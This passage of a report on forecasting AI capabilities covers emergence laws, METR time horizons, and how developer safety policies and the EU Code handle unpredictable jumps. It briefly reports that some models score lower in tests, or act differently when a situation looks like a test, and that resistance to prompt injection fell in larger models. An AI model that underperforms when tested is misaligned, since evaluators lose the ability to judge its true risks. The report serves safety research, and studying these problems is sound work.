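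They don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the network, or bring out an ability that is already there. On MMLU, a very restricted change to the weights moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning did, which fits the second explanation better. Part of the effect on MMLU could come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions with letters, which Madaan and colleagues' models couldn't do even when they had some of the knowledge. Finetuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the multi-step tasks that AI agents carry out.

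### Sampling until something works

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, the method mentioned earlier for measuring very small success rates. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it gives a fixed number of correct answers, usually one or two. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by K. The number of attempts has a cap, such as 100,000.

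When sampling stops at the first success, the estimate 1/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, tends to be too high. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, 1/K averages about 0.7 per cent, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. Some successes may also be unrelated to the ability. For a task in which models identify a film from a row of emoji, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by chance.

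To forecast a larger model's success rate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power law in the number of parameters, N. This gives

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

where c and α are fitted constants. It is the same kind of curve that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark scores, with parameters in place of compute. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on code mixed with general text. They fitted the curve to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model in each series. One version of the forecast used a single curve for the whole test. The other fitted a curve to each question and averaged the results, with the loss on the correct answer helping to fill in questions that had too few successes. The success rates are in per cent:

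| Task | Training data | Measured | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The first HumanEval forecast was almost exact, but probably partly by luck, since the other forecasts from separate curves missed by 2 to 19 per cent of the measured value. The extrapolation was also short, to a model that was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit and used about two and a half times the compute. Still, a test with one attempt per question could easily have missed success rates of a third of a per cent.

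Hu and colleagues also used PassUntil on eight tasks in which a model has to follow an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rose faster with scale than this formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was unclear. Each task had only 20 questions.

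Needing several steps to reach an answer can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole sequence improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a network has several ways to solve a problem and that the best one determines its success. Suppose a network grows tenfold and then tenfold again, and the negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls from 8 to 6.4 to 5.1 for one method and from 20 to 8 to 3.2 for another. The first method is better in the two smaller networks, giving success rates of 0.03 and 0.17 per cent. Extrapolating from those rates gives 0.6 per cent for the largest network, but the second method is better at that size, and the actual rate is about 4 per cent.

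A curve based on two such methods fitted the results more closely, but it had more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial. They fitted the accelerating curves after seeing all the results, so these were not forecasts. If the explanation is right, even very precise measurements of rare successes in small models can fail to predict a later jump, because those successes come from a method that larger models no longer rely on.

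PassUntil also works only on tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Berti and colleagues describe another approach that uses simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate with the later ability. The research they cite found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Timing an ability within one run

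Forecasts of timing within a training run have been most successful for induction heads, the components that continue a repeated sequence by copying. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that uses the batch size and the context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence) to predict when these heads form. Developers choose both values before training starts, so they can make the forecast then. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of their 35 trained models, it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in timing among the rest.

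The training text affects whether the heads form and how strong they become more than it affects when they form. Aoyama and colleagues measured two properties of the text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In a story about Mrs Okafor, for example, reliability depends on how often "Okafor" comes next when "Mrs" appears again.

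The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and those that did not was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 37 per cent when frequency is 10 per cent, and about 20 per cent when frequency is 50 per cent. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with text that had 10 per cent frequency and 90 per cent reliability, but not when the figures were reversed, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. In a separate experiment, they failed to form even when both figures were 90 per cent if each token was otherwise independent of the one before it. A developer would therefore need to know more about a text than its frequency and reliability to predict whether induction heads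 will form.

The timing formula predicts the same timing for every random seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict differences between seeds by watching for the previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction mechanism into five operations. The previous-token head performs the first two, so its appearance is a natural early sign that the rest may follow.

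Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The alarm went off when a head's attention to the previous token reached a fixed level, and the ability counted as present once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the runs acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run. An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

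Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between alarm and ability. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a rule that the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, this rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. It was correct in all 5 runs of a third blind test, at a learning rate it had not been fitted to.

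A forecasting rule also has to avoid false alarms when the ability isn't coming. Howe created runs that couldn't learn induction, either by removing repetition from the text or by using a single layer, and the alarm didn't go off. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. In this language, previous-token heads formed in all 10 runs that were blocked from learning induction, causing a false alarm each time. Requiring early signs of copying in the model's output, as well as previous-token heads, removed all 10 false alarms. In the runs that did learn induction, the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

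These results come from a single-author preprint on small models and one ability. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before each test, but no outside body registered them. There is some evidence from larger models, since previous-token heads appeared before induction in three public model families. In the same data, the timing formula's forecast was too early for the Pythia models, although its constants had been fitted partly to models from that family. For their settings, the formula predicts induction heads at about 820 million tokens, but Howe found them still essentially absent at 1.07 billion and well developed by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion.

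### Named and unnamed abilities

The methods forecast different things and need different information in advance:

| Method | What it forecasts | What the forecaster needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | The pretraining loss at which an ability appears | A test, training examples for the task, and checkpoints not far below the threshold |
| Hu and colleagues | A larger model's success rate | A test with checkable answers and almost no lucky guesses, and small models that occasionally succeed |
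| Aoyama and colleagues | When induction heads form, and whether the text supports them | Batch size, context length, repetition statistics, and earlier runs in which the heads formed |
| Howe | When a particular run acquires an ability | The mechanism, an early part of it to watch, a test of the behaviour, and earlier runs for calibration |

These methods estimate a number, such as a loss or a training step, for an ability that someone has already thought to test. Finding an ability nobody has named would mean searching through everything a model might do, without a test that shows when the search has succeeded. For example, someone could have used PassUntil to look for rare correct sums in the smaller GPT-3 models, but only after deciding to test addition.

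An internal signal that didn't depend on a particular task might help. Howe tried a measure that did not use the right answers, in experiments on networks that generalize long after memorizing their training data. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it gave false alarms in runs that never generalized. It had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter made to the training. Even a reliable signal of this kind would show only that some change was coming, so testers would still have to work out which ability was involved.

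One possible reply, which is partly right, is that safety requires only forecasts for a known list of harms, not a complete inventory of abilities. Snell and colleagues mention deception, biological risks and malware as abilities that policymakers may need time to prepare for. A developer who wants to prevent a model from writing malware doesn't need to know whether it will also learn to unscramble words, and even a short warning about malware would be useful.

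But a harm has to be turned into a specific task before anyone can forecast it. To forecast deception with finetuning, someone would have to decide what counts as successful deception and collect examples of it. PassUntil would require checking thousands of attempts, which may be impractical or dangerous if the task is a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen. Howe points out that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. None of the four studies tested its method on a harmful ability.

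A list of harms can also leave out some of the ways to cause them. Testers who list break-ins to computer systems might track only how well models write malicious code, and miss a model's ability to get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

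## Forecasting frontier models by date

A developer that extrapolates from its own small models knows how much compute each of them used. Outsiders rarely know this about the strongest models, so they usually plot ability against date. On these plots, average ability has risen fairly steadily since 2024, but scores on some individual tests have jumped within months.

### Why the date replaced compute

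Most developers of frontier models no longer publish their training compute, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates instead. Even a published figure would usually be an incomplete measure of scale, because pretraining compute excludes reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. It also excludes the inference compute a finished model uses on each task, and the tools and software that let a model act as an agent.

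Training methods improve as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Training a model a year later may therefore improve it as much as using six times the compute.

A model's release date is a proxy for all these changes. To test how well it predicts benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models and repeatedly used the earlier ones to predict the later ones' scores. Across all the models, training compute was a better predictor than date, with a typical error of 10 percentage points compared with 15 for date. For models at the frontier, the best method used the date to predict a general ability score, the first principal component of several benchmarks, and then converted that into a score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error was 8 points, compared with about 10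 when compute replaced the date. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

### An index of average ability

The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the group, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, although the earliest data are uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*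 (2026).

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. A line rising from that score by 14 points a year reaches about 169 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly four months ahead of it.

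That is a small error for a forecast of nearly two years, but the acceleration in 2024 would have caused a much larger one. A forecaster who extended the old rate of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have been 14 points too low after two years, or about a year behind.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

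probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half of tasks. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

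When METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which success falls to one half, testers need enough tasks on which the model often fails. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-hour tasks. Its horizon is 48 hours if s is 1 and 24 hours if s is 2, and testers can't tell which is right without many longer tasks.

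Errors in the human times affect the length of the horizons more than how fast the horizons grow. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

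Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to be curved instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time could therefore stay constant even if the underlying rate of improvement changed.

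Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential progress continued on tasks a computer can check, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

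### From benchmark tasks to research work

The index and the time horizon have risen together. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's results.

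Naam argues that neither measure predicts how well models do ordinary research work. From the companies' internal data, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolates from the index are 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Task length is also measured differently, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the work may be much faster. This could explain a large part of the gap, though Naam thinks the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

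In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

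### Cyber tasks and ARC-AGI-3

AISI measures an 80 per cent time horizon on tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports two estimates of the horizon's doubling time, 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether these models were exceptions or part of a faster trend.

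The test was also nearly too easy for those two models. The longest task took a person 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The horizon therefore depends partly on how much inference compute the testers allow.

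AISI also tested models on two simulated attacks against small company networks, each requiring a long series of steps. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had completed at most one, so a named model's release date doesn't always determine its ability.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was even steeper. This test places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it must work out. People can solve all of the environments. The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. The Epoch index usually rises by only about 7 points in six months.

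Even this rise looks fairly regular in hindsight. A score's odds are the score divided by the difference between it and 100 per cent. The odds grew about 86-fold in the roughly four months to 24 July (about threefold a month), then nearly fourfold in the next six weeks (about 2.7-fold a month). Under the item response formula, steady growth in ability can produce such a rise. But in March nobody had a second score to estimate the rate from, and a forecaster who expected the odds to double each month would have predicted only about 24 per cent even after six months.

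The September score also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 per cent comes from the Standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models from different developers. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. A forecast would have needed to specify the harness as well as the date.

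### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three agent benchmarks in February 2025. They predicted from release dates how strongly people would prefer a model's answers in public comparisons (its Elo rating), then used the rating to predict benchmark scores. The "low-elicitation" forecasts assumed simple agent software, and the "high-elicitation" ones assumed the best available:

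| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Target score | Forecast date for the target | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 54 per cent | 87 per cent | 90 per cent | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 55 per cent | 66 per cent | 90 per cent | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
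| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | none | 1, the expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high. That is a small error for a forecast made almost a year ahead, especially since the best agent software had raised an earlier Claude model's score from about 33 to 62 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out growth in inference compute, but their forecast for this benchmark was too high.

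AISI's results suggest that a Cybench forecast based on models from early 2025 or before would have been too cautious, although AISI used different tasks. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so almost any plausible outcome would fall inside it.

Experts have also failed to predict large gains. A Forecasting Research Institute panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted a score of 14 per cent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but the actual score was 33 per cent. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, so some of the gap could come from the questions rather than from faster progress than expected.

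### When a trend might break

A line fitted to past scores doesn't explain why they rise at that rate, so forecasters can't use it to predict when the rate will change. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Forecasters could not have predicted this change from the earlier scores alone.

*METR Time Horizons* does give a mechanism for its forecast. It predicts that progress on METR's tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, developers can increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than total compute. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year and total compute grows threefold, a share of 3 per cent becomes 10 per cent after one year and about a third after two. Those growth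 rates can't continue for a third year, because reinforcement learning would then need more than the total compute.

The public index showed no slowdown by November 2026, and progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data that autumn and found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

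Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Naam points out that part of the company's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with an unchanged rate and a single jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend is clear only with unreleased models included. A forecaster who uses release dates may therefore learn of a change in pace months after the developer does.

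METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

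## Safety planning without reliable capability forecasts

Developers have to prepare for dangerous abilities whether or not anyone can forecast them. To plan safeguards, a developer needs to know which dangerous ability will appear, at what scale or date, and whether that leaves enough time to act. Trends over time predict roughly when average ability will reach a given level, but not which abilities a model at that level will have. The emergence law estimates when an ability will appear, but only if a test for it already exists.

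Some safeguards need more warning than others. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It activated the policy's stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The work may not have needed all 20 months, but a few weeks' warning would probably have been too little for a company starting from nothing.

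Defining the ability precisely is also hard. One threshold in the 2026 policy was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Productivity would probably double first, because progress also depends on computing power, so a forecast of when one would double would be wrong for the other.

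### Compute thresholds

The simplest substitute for a forecast is a threshold for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the threshold covered every frontier model at the time and may change. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers of models above it to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters, and 10²⁶ FLOP one with about 910 billion.

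A developer can apply such a rule before training, because it knows how much compute it plans to use. But the rule relies on a link between compute and risk that weakens as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later, slightly less than GPT-3 used. Even if the compute needed only halved each year, the model would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the threshold. Neither threshold counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

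Compute thresholds work better for deciding which models to test than for predicting which will be dangerous. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserving the most expensive tests for a smaller group of models.

### Tests at fixed steps

Anthropic's earlier policies relied on repeated testing. They measured scale in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as additional FLOP. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times higher, however many FLOP it used.

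Anthropic's original policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from finetuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold step but extended the time interval to six months. Anthropic set a time interval because it had no way to convert improvements from finetuning, prompting and similar methods into effective compute.

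Tests at fixed steps protect people only if no ability goes from undetectable to dangerous between two of them. GPT-3's addition scores show how quickly an ability can improve. A curve of the kind Krajewski and colleagues use, fitted to the scores of GPT-3's two largest versions, gives success rates of about 0.01, 8 and 50 per cent for three tests at fourfold steps. If each test had a few hundred sums, the model would almost certainly get none right on the first and about half right on the third.

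The original policy also had a sixfold buffer, so testers would raise the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which an ability became dangerous. If the danger point on the addition curve were 50 per cent success, they would have to raise the alarm at about 2.6 per cent. At that rate, a model would have an 8 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. The buffer also has to be set in advance, which requires knowing how steep the curve will be.

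In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but a buffer is most useful when improvement is no longer smooth. The company replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to estimate informally how much test scores would rise with further training and better elicitation.

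The 2025 policy had another protection that required no forecast. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This makes uncertainty a reason for stronger safeguards, but it also means sometimes applying them to models that don't need them.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a set of capability levels, the safeguards required at each, and a commitment to pause. The new version still lists capability thresholds but no longer specifies in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. Instead, it recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation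 if other developers do not.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it also publishes an account of how that model changes the analysis. If it recognises that an internal model poses significant additional risks, it has 30 days to publish the same kind of account. The schedule therefore depends on dates and releases rather than fixed steps in effective compute.

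Anthropic's commitments to delay development now depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4, released in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

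Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. It also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, even when it had a finished model to test. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Even a perfect forecast of the quick test scores would not have settled how high the risk was.

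### Estimates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, requires something close to a capability forecast. Developers who sign it must define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

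Signatories also schedule lighter tests during development, at points based on measures such as time, training compute or stage of training. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment and for capabilities the tests fail to bring out.

A requirement to forecast when AI systems will reach a given level of ability addresses more of what a planner needs to know than a compute threshold does, because the forecast names a level of ability and a date. But a developer can meet the requirement with an estimate too wide to use for scheduling safeguards. For example, Pimpale and colleagues' interval for when AI systems would match experts on a machine learning benchmark covered nearly eight years.

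### A run with ten times the compute

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, and wants to know whether the new model will have a dangerous ability that the last one lacks. The distance over which researchers have made successful forecasts depends on what they were predicting:

| What the forecast predicts | Furthest lead in compute | Condition |
|---|---|---|
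| Pretraining loss | About 10,000 times | The training data stays much the same |
| Success on programming problems | About 1,000 times | Smaller models sometimes solve the problems |
| Average score over many tasks | About 20 times | Small models score above chance |
| An ability that no available model shows | 4.3 times | Someone has a test and training examples for it |

OpenAI reported the 10,000-fold lead for loss in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but the relevant row here is the last one, which comes from the emergence law's forecast for MMLU. A lead of 4.3 times covers a little under two thirds of the planned increase on a logarithmic scale. An ability that first appears at five or eight times the last model's compute would be beyond the range of a forecast made before training starts.

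The developer could make a second forecast during the run. If the run uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days, it reaches 4.3 times the last model's total compute on day 43, and a forecast from that checkpoint could cover the rest. But on CommonsenseQA the emergence law's lead was only 1.9 times. The developer would then need forecasts before the run and on about days 19, 36 and 69, and would have to finetune and test a checkpoint each time. An unfinished checkpoint may also perform worse than a finished model that used the same compute, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

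The imprecision of these forecasts is a bigger problem. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected scaling law implies that ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss by only about 0.05 nats. A forecast could meet their standard and still be off by more than the entire improvement from that extra compute. The comparison is rough because losses on different texts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore.

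Better algorithms would also increase the range of effective compute that a forecast must cover. If the new run begins six months after the last one and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold increase in compute becomes about a 24-fold increase in effective compute. The test at four times the effective compute then falls about 16 per cent of the way through the run, and the test at sixteen times falls about 65 per cent through.

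Developers could use finetuning more cautiously by treating success after finetuning as the alarm, without trying to calculate when prompting alone will work. Finetuned models usually acquire an ability at a smaller scale than prompted ones, so this should give some warning. It would also produce false alarms, and the developer would still need examples of the dangerous task.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

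OpenAI's levels for cyber capability show how little warning a developer may have. The company's framework describes increasingly dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each requires. In the 2025 version, a model at the High level removes bottlenecks that limit how many cyber operations someone can carry out. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

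OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution, when it launched the model on 5 February (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it began a limited release two days later. The change from High to Critical took just under seven months, and the declaration came 25 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical.

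Before training, OpenAI could have known how it defined the levels, how earlier models performed and how quickly cyber abilities were improving. Based on the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates of the doubling time, the length of cyber tasks models could complete would grow between 1.8-fold and 2.7-fold over those seven months. That trend would have been a good reason to prepare for stronger models, but it would not have shown when one would reach the Critical level, because that level depends on what a model can do to defended systems and not on task length alone.

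All three of OpenAI's public judgements concerned models that already existed. Outsiders can't tell whether the company made a private forecast before training Astra. The case is also evidence that a developer can respond without a forecast, since OpenAI restricted internal work while it was still uncertain. It could act quickly because it had already described the Critical level and built some of the controls for High.

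### Low scores and falling scores

Every test-based safeguard depends on the test detecting the ability. Poor prompting, too few attempts or missing tools can keep a model's score below what it could achieve, a problem called under-elicitation. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having a model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. However, an employee who had worked on the policy wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

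A safety buffer works only while it is larger than the step between tests. Suppose a developer tests a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute and estimates that a dangerous ability is a sixfold increase away. If better prompting improves the model as much as tripling its effective compute would, the buffer shrinks to twofold. The ability could then become dangerous before the next scheduled test, even if the buffer was correct for the original prompt. Some experiments have also found that models score lower in tests than elsewhere, or behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Additional prompting may not correct this.

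Inverse scaling misleads testers in a different way, because a correctly measured trend may reverse at larger scales. On the Hindsight Neglect task, scores fell as models grew, then recovered sharply in the largest PaLM model and in GPT-4. If a harmful ability followed the same path, a developer who extrapolated the decline would wrongly expect larger models to be safer.

A protective behaviour can also improve with scale and then decline. On the Prompt Injection task, models got better at ignoring instructions hidden in a text up to about 10²¹ FLOP, then got worse. A developer who tested only smaller models would have expected the largest ones to be the most resistant. Developers should therefore retest safeguards as well as dangerous abilities when they scale up, and should not skip a test because earlier models did badly on it.

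### Margins or frequent measurement

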